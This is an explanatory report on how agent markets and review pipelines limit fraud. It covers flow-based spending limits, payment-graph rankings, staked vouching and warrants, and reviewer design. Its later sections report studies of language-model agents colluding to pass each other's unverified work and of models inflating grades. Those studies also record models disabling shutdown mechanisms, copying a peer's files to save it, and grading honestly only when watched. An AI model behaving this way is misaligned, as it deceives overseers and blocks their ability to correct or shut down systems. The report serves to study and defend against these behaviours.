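A score that resists collusive rings can help a buyer choose between two agents, but it doesn't help the buyer decide how much to pay either of them in advance. An agent can honestly earn a high score on one-cent lookups, then take payment for a $5,000 order and disappear. Several systems are therefore designed on the assumption that some endorsements will be false, and they limit how much anyone can lose by relying on them.

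### The narrowest cut

Maximum flow, which the last section used as a score, becomes a spending limit if each pipe's width is a dollar amount. Suppose a buyer has links of $10 to agent A and $5 to agent B. A has a $3 link to one member of a ring, and B has a $2 link to another. The ring's members have recorded $1,000 sales to each other.

At most $5 can flow from the buyer to any ring member, because everything has to pass through the $3 link or the $2 link. Those two links form a *cut*, a set of links whose removal would leave no path between the two sides. The buyer's own links form another cut, which totals $15. By a theorem from the 1950s, the maximum flow always equals the total of the smallest cut. The ring can add a thousand members and record sales of a million dollars each without raising the $5 total of the cut at its edge.

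A spending limit can hold a thousand fakes to $5 in total, even though each could still score 5, if each payment uses up the links it relies on. Once the buyer has paid $5 to one fake, the limit allows no payment to the other 999.

### Turning trust into payment limits

Post, Shah and Mislove, in *Bazaar* (2011), applied this idea to sites such as eBay, where one seller had used 260 accounts and fake praise to steal over $717,000. In their design, the link between two users has a capacity equal to the total value of their successful trades. Before a sale, the site checks whether the flow from the buyer to the seller covers the price. If it doesn't, the site can block the sale or insist on escrow.

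If the flow covers the price, the site holds that amount along the paths the flow took. In the example, a $4 purchase from the ring leaves only $1 for all other purchases from its members. If the buyer reports a good trade, the site restores the links and adds a new $4 link between buyer and seller. If the buyer complains, the site makes the hold permanent. After a neutral report or no report, the site restores the links but adds nothing. Cheats often take many orders in the days before the first complaint arrives, and the hold limits the total value of those orders.

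A ring can therefore steal no more than the total width of its links to honest users, and it has to earn most of that width through honest sales. This limits the damage but doesn't make fraud unprofitable. Suppose an agent sells $1,000 of good translations that cost it $20 in computing. It has made a $980 profit and may now be able to steal up to $1,000 more. An eBay seller had to buy and post real goods to make the same sales.

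Newcomers have no links, so Bazaar gives them two ways to get some. Friends can lend them links, and lose some of their own if the newcomer cheats. The newcomer can also leave a deposit with the site, which creates links of the same value and keeps the money if the newcomer uses the links for fraud.

Post and colleagues tested the design on 90 days of feedback from eBay's British site, covering almost nine million purchases. Among users with at least five trades, it would have wrongly flagged between 1.1% and 4.7% of good sales, depending on the category. They estimated it would have flagged £164,791 of sales that ended in negative feedback, or 36% of the total. That estimate compares the value of each seller's bad sales with the value of its good ones, without replaying the sales in order. Some of those buyers may have been disappointed rather than defrauded.

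*AgentValve*, published in October 2026, adapts Bazaar to agents that pay each other on a blockchain. Its links run one way, so receiving money from someone doesn't commit an agent to trusting them. A contract checks the route, pays the seller and reserves the links in a single step, which stops two simultaneous purchases from relying on the same dollar of trust.

A new seller can get its first link from a seed by paying a fee equal to the link's width. If it pays $5 and then steals $5, it only breaks even, and splitting the fee among many fake accounts gains it nothing. This works only if the seller can never recover the fee, so honest newcomers lose that money too.

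A malicious buyer can also attack such a system by routing a payment through honest agents and then complaining falsely, which erases trust between those agents. AgentValve limits the damage by capping the length of routes. If a route can have at most six links, attackers can erase at most $5 of trust between honest agents for every dollar they have paid to honest sellers.

To test the loss limit, AgentValve's developers attached up to 10,000 fake agents to a trust network derived from Ethereum transactions. The amount honest agents could lose stayed constant, whereas it grew 10,000-fold under a policy that counted positive ratings. This result follows from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the program works as intended.

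The share of honest payments that would get through is less certain. On the Ethereum network, which had only 1,055 agents and 1,628 links, the contract would have accepted just half of 100 sample payments, even with the most generous route limits tested. For 44 of the other 50, the network had too little trust to carry the payment by any route. All the sample payments went through in a denser artificial network of 8,192 agents. Agent markets today look more like the Ethereum network, so a strict limit would block a lot of honest trade.

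Fees are another obstacle. Accepting a payment over one direct link cost between 4 and 21 cents on Ethereum, several times the price of a one-cent lookup.

The limit also covers only what honest agents can lose at one time. Suppose a seller with $5 of trust delivers translations with subtle errors, which customers notice only after the deadline for complaints. The contract restores the seller's links, and the seller can take another $5 the following week. A longer deadline would let customers report more of these cases but would tie up honest agents' links for longer. Malicious buyers can also exploit the deadline by repeatedly reserving links and staying silent until it passes.

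### Ranking providers by who pays them

*Anduin*, released in November 2026 by researchers at the payments company Circle, uses maximum flow to recommend sellers based on the public record of x402 payments, without ratings. Circle has a commercial interest in x402 because it issues the digital dollar USDC. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that x402 payments settle almost entirely in USDC.

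Anduin draws a graph with buyers on one side and providers on the other. Each link is as wide as the amount the buyer has paid the provider in the past 90 days. The system reaches a new provider in three steps: from the buyer to a provider it already pays, then to another customer of that provider, and then to the new provider, which that customer pays.

Suppose a buyer has paid provider P $10 and provider Q $5. Under the basic flow rule, no newcomer can score above 15, because at most $15 of flow can leave the buyer. An attacker who wants to promote a new provider, N, creates a fake customer and has it pay N $8. This payment costs the attacker only the transaction fee, since the attacker owns both accounts. But flow can reach the fake customer only through P or Q, so to pass $8 of it on to N, the fake customer must actually spend $8 at P or Q. Splitting the $8 among ten fake customers doesn't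 lower this cost.

The flow rule gives many providers the same score because they all reach the buyer's limit, so Anduin has two looser rules. The *sum rule* gives each fellow customer its own copy of the buyer's links and adds up the results. The *amplified rule* pools those copies, so a customer who spends a lot can use capacity that others leave idle. For example, suppose the buyer has paid a known provider $4. One fellow customer has paid $8 each to that provider and a new one, and another has paid $1 to each. The new provider scores 4 under the flow rule, 5 under the sum rule and 8 under the amplified rule.

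The security proofs apply to an attacker that can create any number of identities and move money between them for a small fee, but controls none of the providers the buyer already pays. Such an attacker can't, under any of the three rules, raise a fake provider's score above what it has spent at those providers. Only the flow rule also keeps the score within the limit set by the buyer's own spending.

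The researchers collected 66 million payments made over 157 days, worth $6.1 million in total, with a median of one cent. Using payments up to 21 June 2026, they tried to predict which new provider each buyer would pay first in the next 30 days. Of 136,646 buyers, only 813 went on to pay an established provider that was new to them, so the results describe a small and unusually active group. The researchers also calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to rank a fake provider first, or in the top ten, on all 813 buyers' lists.

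| Rule | Buyers whose next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage (number of customers) | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Collaborative filtering (number of fellow customers) | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
| Sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $961 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

Under the amplified rule, reaching first place costs 20% of everything the 813 buyers had spent. That is about 23 times what it costs under collaborative filtering, the standard method behind "customers also bought" lists. The two methods are about equally accurate, so Anduin's advantage is in security.

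The paper's headline accuracy, 23.6%, comes from a version of the amplified rule that uses the logarithm of the dollars paid. The paper gives no attack costs for that version, which is probably cheaper to manipulate. Suppose the buyer has paid a known provider $100, and an honest customer has paid that provider and a new one $100 each. The honest customer contributes ln(1 + 100), or 4.6. Seven fake customers who spend $1 each contribute 7 × ln(1 + 1), or 4.9, so $7 from fake customers outweighs $100 from an honest one.

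First place is also the hardest position to get. If an agent picks from a shortlist of ten, an attacker only needs a place in the top ten, which costs less than 3% of the buyers' spending. The attacker also doesn't need to target all 813 buyers. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and first place on its list cost $291, which one successful fraud could easily repay.

The accuracy figures measure whether Anduin predicts a buyer's next choice, not whether the choice was good. Paying for a useless report still widens the buyer's link to the seller, whereas in Bazaar a complaint would narrow the buyer's links. Some of the payments may not be real purchases. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) points out that an x402 payment doesn't show whether the two parties have different owners. Anduin's researchers removed self-payments, but a payment from an operator to its own second wallet looks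 like any other purchase.

### When a known provider helps the attacker

The protection depends heavily on known providers being honest. If P secretly refunds 90% of what the fake customer spends, the $8 link costs the attacker $0.80. The public record still shows an $8 sale, and P can take a share of N's profits in return.

The attacker may not need P's help. Anduin's calculation counts money spent at an honest provider as lost, but the attacker gets something in return. If P sells access to a language model that the attacker would have paid for anyway, the link costs nothing extra.

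The problem is worse if the attacker owns one of the known providers. Suppose it owns Q and earned the buyer's $5 with an honest job. It can then create 100 fake customers who each appear to pay $5 to Q and $5 to N. Under the flow rule, the fake customers all share the buyer's $5 link to Q, so N scores 5. Under the sum and amplified rules, each fake customer brings its own copy of that link, so N scores 500. The fees for the 200 payments total $3.40, at an average of 1.7 cents each.

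So a single dishonest supplier can defeat the two rules that predict well. The flow rule predicts poorly but still limits the harm, so a buyer could rank providers with the amplified rule and never pay a new one more than its score under the flow rule.

### Vouching with money at stake

In all these systems, a cheated buyer still loses money. DeFigueiredo and Barr, in *TrustDavis* (2005), proposed that those who vouch for a cheat should repay the victim. A reference is a promise to pay up to a stated amount if the party vouched for misbehaves. References form a network, and the maximum flow through it between two strangers is the largest sale they can insure.

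In one example, a buyer wants to pay $150 to a seller they don't know. The buyer's friend, V1, gives a $100 reference for the seller. V1 also knows V2, who gives the seller a $50 reference, and V1 guarantees that V2 will pay. If the goods never arrive, the buyer collects $100 from V1 and $50 from V2. If V2 refuses to pay, V1 covers that $50. Newcomers whom nobody knows can leave a deposit with a member, who then vouches for them up to that amount.

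Vouchers charge a premium for the risk, and DeFigueiredo and Barr work out the lowest one that keeps a voucher from gradually going broke. Let f be the share of its funds that the voucher risks on each deal, p the chance that a deal fails, and c the premium per dollar insured. The voucher's funds hold steady in the long run if

(1 − p) ln(1 + fc) + p ln(1 + fc − f) = 0.

If 5% of deals fail, a voucher that risks a tenth of its funds each time has to charge about $5.25 per $100 insured. One that risks nine-tenths has to charge about $10.10, because a few failures in a row would nearly wipe it out. For the same deal, a rich voucher can therefore charge roughly half as much as a poor one that judges sellers equally well. As a result, the richest agents can come to dominate staked vouching even if they aren't the best judges.

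An underwriter can reduce this advantage by varying the stake with the risk. In *Quantifying Trust* (2026), the underwriter asks for almost no collateral on jobs it considers safe and nearly the full amount on risky ones. If a job fails, the agent's collateral covers the customer's loss first, and the underwriter pays the rest. This helps a poor agent whose work looks safe, but the underwriter bears the loss when its estimate is wrong.

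Someone also has to decide whether a claim is valid, because a buyer can receive a good translation and say it never arrived. In TrustDavis, each voucher deals only with its direct contacts and risks no more than it would trust either side with. The voucher has to find out who is lying. DeFigueiredo and Barr left simulations of the whole scheme to later work.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) leaves the decision about whether an agent broke a promise to a verifier that follows a rule fixed in advance. The agent's provider deposits money behind a specific promise, such as that the agent will send email only to one address. Software records what the agent does, and the provider posts a cryptographic fingerprint of the record on a blockchain. A customer who suspects a violation posts a bond and files a challenge. The verifier then checks the record against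 the fingerprint and the promise, and the customer gets paid if the promise was broken. This suits promises that a program can check. Assessing the quality of a legal summary still takes judgement, and a colluding ring could try to have one of its own members act as the judge.

Rings can also abuse the insurance. Suppose one member stakes $100 on another, who takes ten $50 orders on the same day and delivers nothing. The ring gains $500 and loses the $100 stake. TrustDavis guards against this by checking, before each sale, whether another sale is already using the same reference.

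A ring may get its stake back by having a fake customer claim it. If all claims are paid from the same pool, the fake customer can arrange to be "cheated", claim first and leave nothing for the real victims. The escrow in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* sets money aside only when a customer files a challenge. To prevent this, it would need to reserve a separate amount for each open job.

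Members of a ring can also create a misleading record by insuring hundreds of fake sales to each other, passing the premiums around and never filing a claim. An underwriter that looks only at the number of claims would consider them very safe. The underwriter should count only sales to customers outside the ring, which again requires knowing who is in it.

### Warrants in markets of language-model agents

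A seller can also stake money on its own claims, an arrangement economists call a warrant. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested warrants in a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin, where ten sellers and ten buyers traded for ten rounds. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and the researchers ran each version five times.

A high-quality product cost the seller $4 to make and sold for $8. A low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3, but a seller could advertise it as high-quality and charge $8. Cheating therefore made a profit of $6 a sale, compared with $4 for honestly selling a high-quality product. In one version of the market, buyers could only leave ratings. In the other, sellers could also stake $8 on a claim of high quality. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and received the stake if the claim was false.

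If buyers challenge a share p of false claims, cheating under a warrant earns 6 − 8p dollars on average. That is less than the $4 earned by being honest when p is more than 1/4.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357 | 462 |
| Low-quality products sold as high-quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

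Fraudulent sales fell from about 13% to 3% of all sales. In an earlier experiment with 250 human participants, Mehta, Nichols and colleagues also found that staked claims limited deceptive selling (*Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, 2025).

But ratings had little chance to work in the simulation. Buyers had more money than they could spend on the available goods, and every product sold, so a seller with terrible ratings lost no customers. The comparison shows that warrants help when ratings have no consequences, but it doesn't show that they outperform a working reputation system. Challenges also always revealed the truth, which is unrealistic for most of what agents sell.

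Warrants were also voluntary, and everything sold with or without one, so a purely selfish seller would have skipped the warrant and made $6 by cheating every time. The GPT-4o sellers mostly didn't, so part of the improvement comes from how that model responds to such rules. A model that reasons more carefully about its payoffs might cheat more.

Lei and colleagues then put the sellers under pressure by planting messages in the sellers' shared channel. When the messages described rising fees or heavy debts, warrants kept fraud close to zero. When they described a price war, there were 8.0 fraudulent sales per run with warrants and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs. The price war was fictional, since the platform set all the prices. The messages made the warrants much less effective without changing the sellers' payoffs.

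An agent that vouches for someone else faces the same calculation as a seller with a warrant. If a false vouch earns it $2 and only one in a hundred leads to a successful claim, its stake has to exceed $200 to make false vouching unprofitable. Most agents that sell one-cent lookups couldn't afford that much.

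## Choosing reviewers in a pipeline who will reject each other's bad work

Stakes are hard to use when an agent earns a cent a job, but a pipeline owner who runs all the agents can instead decide who reviews whom, what each reviewer sees and remembers, and what it earns for its verdict.

The writer submits its output for an acceptance verdict, usually with evidence such as a test log. The reviewer applies an acceptance rule and either passes the work on or sends it back. Everyday pressure on reviewers tends to favour passing work, because a wrongful rejection causes immediate delay and extra expense, while a wrongful pass may stay hidden for months.

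The pressure to pass bad work grows when two agents review each other. Suppose a rejection costs the writer 10 cents in rework, and a reviewer that passes bad work has a one in ten chance of losing 20 cents for it. A reviewer that never submits work loses 2 cents on average by passing bad work and gains nothing, so it does better to reject. But if two agents review each other, and each answers a rejection with a rejection, then rejecting bad work costs the reviewer 10 cents while passing it still costs only 2, so both do better by being lenient. A test suite or a reviewer from outside the pair doesn't face this penalty for rejecting bad work.

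### A rule that nobody can follow

In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) had two agents, Alice and Bob, work through a series of episodes. In each episode, both agents did a task, such as deciding whether a piece of code had a bug, and then judged whether the other had done its task correctly. The rule let them accept an answer only on the basis of the other agent's complete raw log, the record of every tool call it made.

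The agents cannot send that log. In the version that *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) later used, logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, and each agent can send only two messages of 200 characters. Rejection is therefore the only verdict that complies with the rule.

But the reward favours acceptance. An agent earns 10 points for correctly judging the other's answer, and another 10 if the other correctly judges its own. When both answers are right, each agent earns 20 points if both accept and nothing if both reject.

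Cahyono reports that Shi and colleagues found collusion in 94% of runs across ten models, counting a run as collusive if both agents accepted in at least one episode. Some pairs openly agreed to collude. In one of Cahyono's own runs, a Gemini agent proposed that they "accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". In other pairs, one agent privately decided that a summary was good enough and began accepting.

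### What ends the habit

Cahyono tested what stops collusion once it has started. The agents worked on code tasks and ran on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, GPT-6-Luna or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Once a pair had accepted each other's work in two episodes, Cahyono saved its history, then continued it from that point under a range of conditions. There were 45 histories, 15 for each model, and 1,325 runs in all, including controls and side experiments. Because every condition started from the same histories, differences between conditions don't come from how the collusion began.

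| Episodes in which both agents accepted | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Fine of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Fine of 10 points, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, past chat deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
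| Reward stops, private reflections deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reward stops, reasons for past verdicts deleted | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pairs that never had a reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward started the collusion, since pairs that never had a reward didn't collude in any of their ten episodes. But removing it didn't end the collusion, even when every episode opened with a notice that rewards had stopped and the rule was unchanged. GPT-6-Luna's collusion rate fell from 83% to 56%, but the drop was not consistent enough across histories to rule out chance. A DeepSeek agent noted in its private reasoning that the reward was gone and that it should still follow the protocol, then accepted anyway.

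The fines were too small to be a fair test, so their apparent failure is weak evidence against fines. Agents lost 10 points for each acceptance without the full log. When both accepted correct work this way, each still earned 20 − 10 = 10 points, compared with nothing if both rejected it. Mutual rejection would have been better for them only if the fine had exceeded 20 points. GPT-6-Luna's collusion fell much further when the same fine came with a message explaining which rule the agent had broken, so for that model the explanation had more effect than the fine.

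The agents' memory sustained the collusion. Wiping all of it ended the collusion in every history, but deleting just one part ended it in only one of nine cases. In a small follow-up with five GPT-6-Luna histories, Cahyono let the agents remember only their last few episodes after the reward had stopped. With two episodes of memory, they stopped colluding immediately. With five, they colluded in 6 of the first 25 episodes and in none of the next 25, once the rewarded episodes had dropped out of memory.

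Wiping the agents' memory also doesn't reliably stop collusion if the incentive to collude remains. When the reward continued after both agents had lost their memory, the pairs colluded again in 12%, 79% and 16% of the next five episodes.

Cahyono replaced one agent in each pair by wiping its memory and keeping its name, with mixed results. With the reward stopped, the wiped agent never accepted unverified work, so no pair colluded. But the agent that kept its memory still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. When Cahyono told the GPT-6-Luna agents that their partner was new, the figure stayed at 73%.

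While the reward stayed in place, keeping one of the original agents made collusion more likely to return in GPT-6-Luna and Gemini pairs. GPT-6-Luna pairs with one original agent colluded again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs colluded again every time in both cases. An owner who removes one bad reviewer and changes nothing else may therefore find that the replacement colludes too.

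Making the rule possible to follow was the most effective change. Cahyono told the agents that the character limit no longer applied and that they could send complete logs, then made Bob's work faulty for three episodes. Among agents with a history of collusion, GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek each accepted none of 45 faulty pieces of work, and Gemini accepted 2 of 45. Agents with no memory accepted none. The change worked from the first episode and didn't require anyone to catch a violation.

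All of Bob's work in that test was faulty, so an agent that had gone back to rejecting everything would have scored just as well. The result shows that colluders stop passing bad work once they can see it, but it doesn't show how much good work they would still pass.

### Collusion or common sense?

These agents arguably behaved sensibly. They had instructions to maximise their reward while following a rule that would have made them reject every correct answer. Many human reviewers would also accept a good summary if their review form were impossible to fill in.

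Some of Cahyono's side experiments with GPT-6-Luna support this. An auditor asked the agents whether their partner's full log had arrived, and the partner lost 10 points if the answer was an honest "no". None of the 60 answers from colluding agents was a lie. In another experiment, Bob gave a wrong answer, admitted that two tests had failed, and asked Alice to accept it anyway as a favour. Colluding agents agreed in only 2 of 27 cases. They had relaxed one rule without becoming generally dishonest. On a database search task, a notice that the reward had stopped nearly ended the collusion, which occurred in 1 of 25 episodes. However, this result is based on only five histories.

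Cahyono accepts that the behaviour began as a reasonable adaptation, but argues that it's harder to justify continuing it after the reward has stopped and with a new partner who follows the rule. Even this is open to some doubt, because for several episodes the agents had received feedback that rewarded them for accepting summaries, and they didn't learn from the notice that this had been wrong. They could have taken the feedback as the best guide to what their operator wanted.

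The danger to a pipeline's owner is much the same either way. Agents with no history read the same rule and followed it, so the wording was clear enough, and experience led the other agents to depart from it. An owner who reads the rule will believe that a reviewer has examined every log, when reviewers are relying on whatever the writer chooses to mention in the summary. This does no harm while the summaries are honest and the work is good. Cahyono didn't measure how often bad work was approved because its summary left out the failures, which would be the most useful number for deciding how much this matters.

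### Reviewers that know what a bad grade will do

A reviewer may also go easy on a colleague because of the consequences of a low mark. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, in a fictional company where an honest evaluation would get another AI agent shut down and nobody asked the models to protect it.

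In two of the scenarios, the model scores another agent's work. In one, it summarises a year of the agent's financial results and gives a grade from A to C. The results show steady losses, so the correct grade under the company's guidelines is a C, which triggers the shutdown. In the other, it marks 20 of the agent's answers against a benchmark, and the answers are bad enough to fall below the cut-off. The researchers also varied the history between the two agents, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

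Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro invented technical justifications for counting wrong answers as right, reasoning that this would lift its colleague above the cut-off. Some models graded honestly when they believed that people were watching and inflated the scores when they didn't. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do work that would lead to a shutdown.

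Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted colleague in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a colleague's files to safety in up to 97%. These are the paper's most striking rates, but they don't measure how often a model will inflate a score. For scores, the researchers report how far the marks rose above a baseline, rather than the share of evaluations that were dishonest.

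*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, confirmed that the models tilt their evaluations in favour of colleagues, especially those they have worked well with. It didn't confirm the size of the effect. Gemini 3 Flash's results differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points, and when Potter and colleagues re-ran that model, they also got different results. Another weakness is that both studies used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and old model, to extract the scores from the transcripts.

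The replication also had four models grade a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. They were about as lenient as they were towards an AI agent, so loyalty among machines is an unlikely explanation. The models seem reluctant to harm anyone they grade, much like the employers in an earlier section who gave four stars to workers they would never hire again.

Critics of similar experiments have argued that the prompts push models into misbehaving. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves once prompts no longer stressed the importance of the goal. Dawn Song, who led the research on peer preservation, replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team's scenarios are still unusual, because few pipelines shut an agent down over one bad report, and even fewer tell the reviewer about it. An owner can avoid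 most of the problem by asking the reviewer only for a list of faults and letting another part of the system decide the consequences.

### When it helps to mix model families

If two agents share a model, the reviewer may favour the writer's work simply because it resembles its own. This bias is hard to measure, since a Qwen judge might prefer Qwen's answers out of bias or because they are better.

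*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much judges favour their own model family by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, all now old) compared pairs of answers, making 9,312 judgements. Qwen's answers got 62.0% of the support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, so the Qwen judge's preference for its own family added 7.6 percentage points. The other judges shared the rest of the Qwen judge's support for those answers. All four families favoured their own answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

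Judges most likely favor answers from their own model family because those answers are familiar. On average, each word of these answers was about twice as predictable to a judge as a word from another family's answers, and controlling for predictability reduced the estimated bias by 61%. Familiarity would also explain why hiding the writer's name reduces the bias so little. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, on medical questions, hiding which model wrote an answer removed only about 8% of judges' preference for their own.

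Other studies disagree about how general the bias is:

| Study | What judges did with their own model's or family's work |
|---|---|
| *Play Favorites* (2025) | GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers; Llama and Mistral models showed no bias towards their families |
| *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) | Of 20 models, 8 favoured their own answers, 9 marked them down and 3 did neither |
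| *CAREBench* (2026) | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as a group were modestly less likely to find their own family's answers unacceptable |
| *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) | No effect in any of three families |
| *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) | Gemma (+3.8%) and Llama (+2.6%) slightly favoured their families; Qwen (−2.8%) was harder on its own |

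*CAREBench*, which tests whether models respond safely where children are at risk, is the closest to a pipeline, because its judges decide whether an answer is acceptable rather than which of two they prefer. The results together suggest that the bias is usually small and depends on the model, so an owner should measure it in the actual reviewer before redesigning anything around it. Presentation order can matter more. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the judges picked a different winner 55% of the time.

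A stronger reason to mix families is that a different model may notice different mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared models checking their own solutions, solutions from their own family and solutions from other families, and found that checks across families often helped more. As models got stronger, they became worse at checking themselves and better at checking others, so the benefit of an outside model may grow.

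Mixing models does much less to prevent collusion when the agents are rewarded for it. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues found in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) that models from one family more easily arrive at the same choice without communicating, which gave some reason to hope that mixing would help more. But when Cahyono replaced one colluding agent with a newcomer running on a different model and kept the reward, collusion re-formed within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. Pairs of the same mixed models with no history colluded in 38 of 90 runs.

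Which model joined the pipeline mattered more than whether it differed from its partner. When the partner was a GPT-6-Luna agent with a history of collusion, collusion resumed in 12 of 15 runs with a DeepSeek newcomer, 15 of 30 with a second GPT-6-Luna agent, and 6 of 15 with a Gemini agent. DeepSeek relaxes the rule quickly whoever its partner is, so adding it for variety would have made that pipeline worse. An owner should first test how readily each candidate relaxes the rule on its own, then use variety to choose among those that pass.

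### Letting a third agent decide

Agents can review each other's work productively if neither of them makes the final decision. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Forty-five agents with identical prompts, each on its own virtual machine, shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. A separate arbiter agent then decided whether each reported flaw was real and new.

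The group, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws, while agents that worked alone on assigned sections of code found 21. But the group used 27 million tokens (the units of text that models process) to the lone agents' 6.5 million, and about half of its finds were in parts of the projects that the lone agents weren't told to search. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in flaws found per token when only the core code is counted. The methods complemented each other well, since they found only 12 of the same flaws.

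The experiment shows that agents can review each other at scale and still produce useful results, but it had no version without peer review or without the arbiter, so we can't tell how much either contributed. Several conditions probably helped. Agents can often demonstrate a security flaw by triggering it, which leaves reviewers less room to be lenient. The agents didn't build on each other's findings, so one agent's mistake did not spoil another's work. A pair that praised each other's false alarms would still have had to convince the arbiter.

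An arbiter can share its reviewers' blind spots, though, and here the arbiter and reviewers all ran on Claude. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their code branches the same name.

A high acceptance rate also doesn't show that a group is working well. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a fantasy game together for 12 hours. Older models left most of their proposed changes unmerged, while newer ones merged most of theirs, but all the games were bad.

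### Weighing reviewers that may turn

When several agents answer the same question, the owner can combine their answers. In a *multi-agent debate*, the agents answer separately, read each other's answers and revise their own, and then a rule turns the results into one decision. If the rule gives more weight to agents with good records, an agent can answer honestly for a hundred rounds and then use the influence it has earned to push through a wrong answer.

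*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule designed for this situation. In its example, ten agents have to find the centre of a circle. Seven give the correct answer, (3, −1), and three malicious agents with excellent records give (3, 1). If each malicious agent has a weight of 3 and each honest agent a weight of 1, the wrong answer wins by 9 to 7.

Before the vote, MiniRep estimates the quality of each current answer, partly from how many other agents support it and partly from a small language model's judgement. A second small program checks for signs of manipulation, such as an answer that changes unexpectedly during the debate. Agents with doubtful answers count for less in that vote, however good their records are.

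The system then caps the total weight of agents that run on the same model, so an attacker gains little from running many copies. If the three malicious agents share a model and the cap is 4 per model, the correct answer wins 7 to 4, provided that no more than four of the honest agents share a model. After the vote, MiniRep updates each agent's record, and an agent that behaved suspiciously has to earn back its influence over later rounds.

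Zhang and colleagues tried seven kinds of attack, including agents that build up a good record before attacking, agents that coordinate on one wrong answer, and agents that change a single number in otherwise honest work. On MATH, a set of competition problems, agents debating under attack reached the right answer 62.0% of the time with MiniRep and 54.4% with the best alternative. Without an attack, the figures were 66.8% and 59.3%. MiniRep beat every alternative, including EigenTrust, in 84 of the 112 combinations of agents and attacks on MATH, and in all 28 that used ten agents on varied models. On other tasks without an attack, the results were mixed.

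The method depends on knowing which agents share a model. An owner who runs the whole pipeline knows this, but in an open market an operator could lie about it. Support from other agents also counts in an answer's favour, so a reviewer that is alone in spotting a fault may lose influence even though it is right. And because every agent has to do the same task, a debate among ten costs roughly ten times as much as a single review, which limits it to decisions worth the expense.

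### What to fix first

An owner should check the acceptance rule first, because if reviewers can't comply with it, the other measures have to work against it. To test the rule, the owner can give the job to reviewers with no history and no reward. If they reject everything, including work known to be good, the rule probably requires evidence they never receive. The owner can then provide that evidence or ask for less. In one of Cahyono's tests, a new rule required only the last line of the partner's test output, and colluding agents supplied it in 55 of 60 cases. But an agent can invent a line of text, so it's safer to let the reviewer run the tests itself.

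Reviewers also need the full evidence, meaning the work, the logs and the test results. They don't need the writer's argument that the work is good, which Sumner withheld from Bun's reviewers. If several reviewers see different parts of the evidence, they should record their findings before they talk. In an experiment by Anthropic, groups of four agents chose between two options, with the facts favouring the better one scattered among them. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on the other models between 17% and 36%, because the agents settled on what they all already knew.

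The next step is to make sure that acceptance isn't the easiest way to earn a reward. Rewarding all correct verdicts equally doesn't achieve this when most work is good. Suppose 95% of submissions are sound and a correct verdict earns 10 points. A reviewer that accepts everything unread averages 9.5 points a job, and one that rejects everything averages 0.5. If a correct rejection earns 190 points instead, both average 9.5, and only a reviewer that can tell good work from bad averages more, up to 19. Because the bonus is so large, a writer might insert easy bugs for a friendly reviewer to find, so the owner should give it only for faults whose origin is known.

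Once the incentives are fixed, the owner can break up reciprocal pairs. The simplest way is to use reviewers that never submit work. If all agents must do both, random assignment weakens the threat of revenge. In the example at the start of this section, a rejection cost the reviewer 10 cents because its partner always reviewed its work next. In a pool of 20 agents, the partner has only a 1 in 19 chance of being the next reviewer, so the expected cost falls to about half a cent, less than the 2 cents that a lenient reviewer risks. But rotating agents while the old reward is still in place could do harm, since Cahyono's colluding agents drew newcomers in. Clearing reviewers' memory between jobs would help prevent that, but they would also lose anything useful they had learned.

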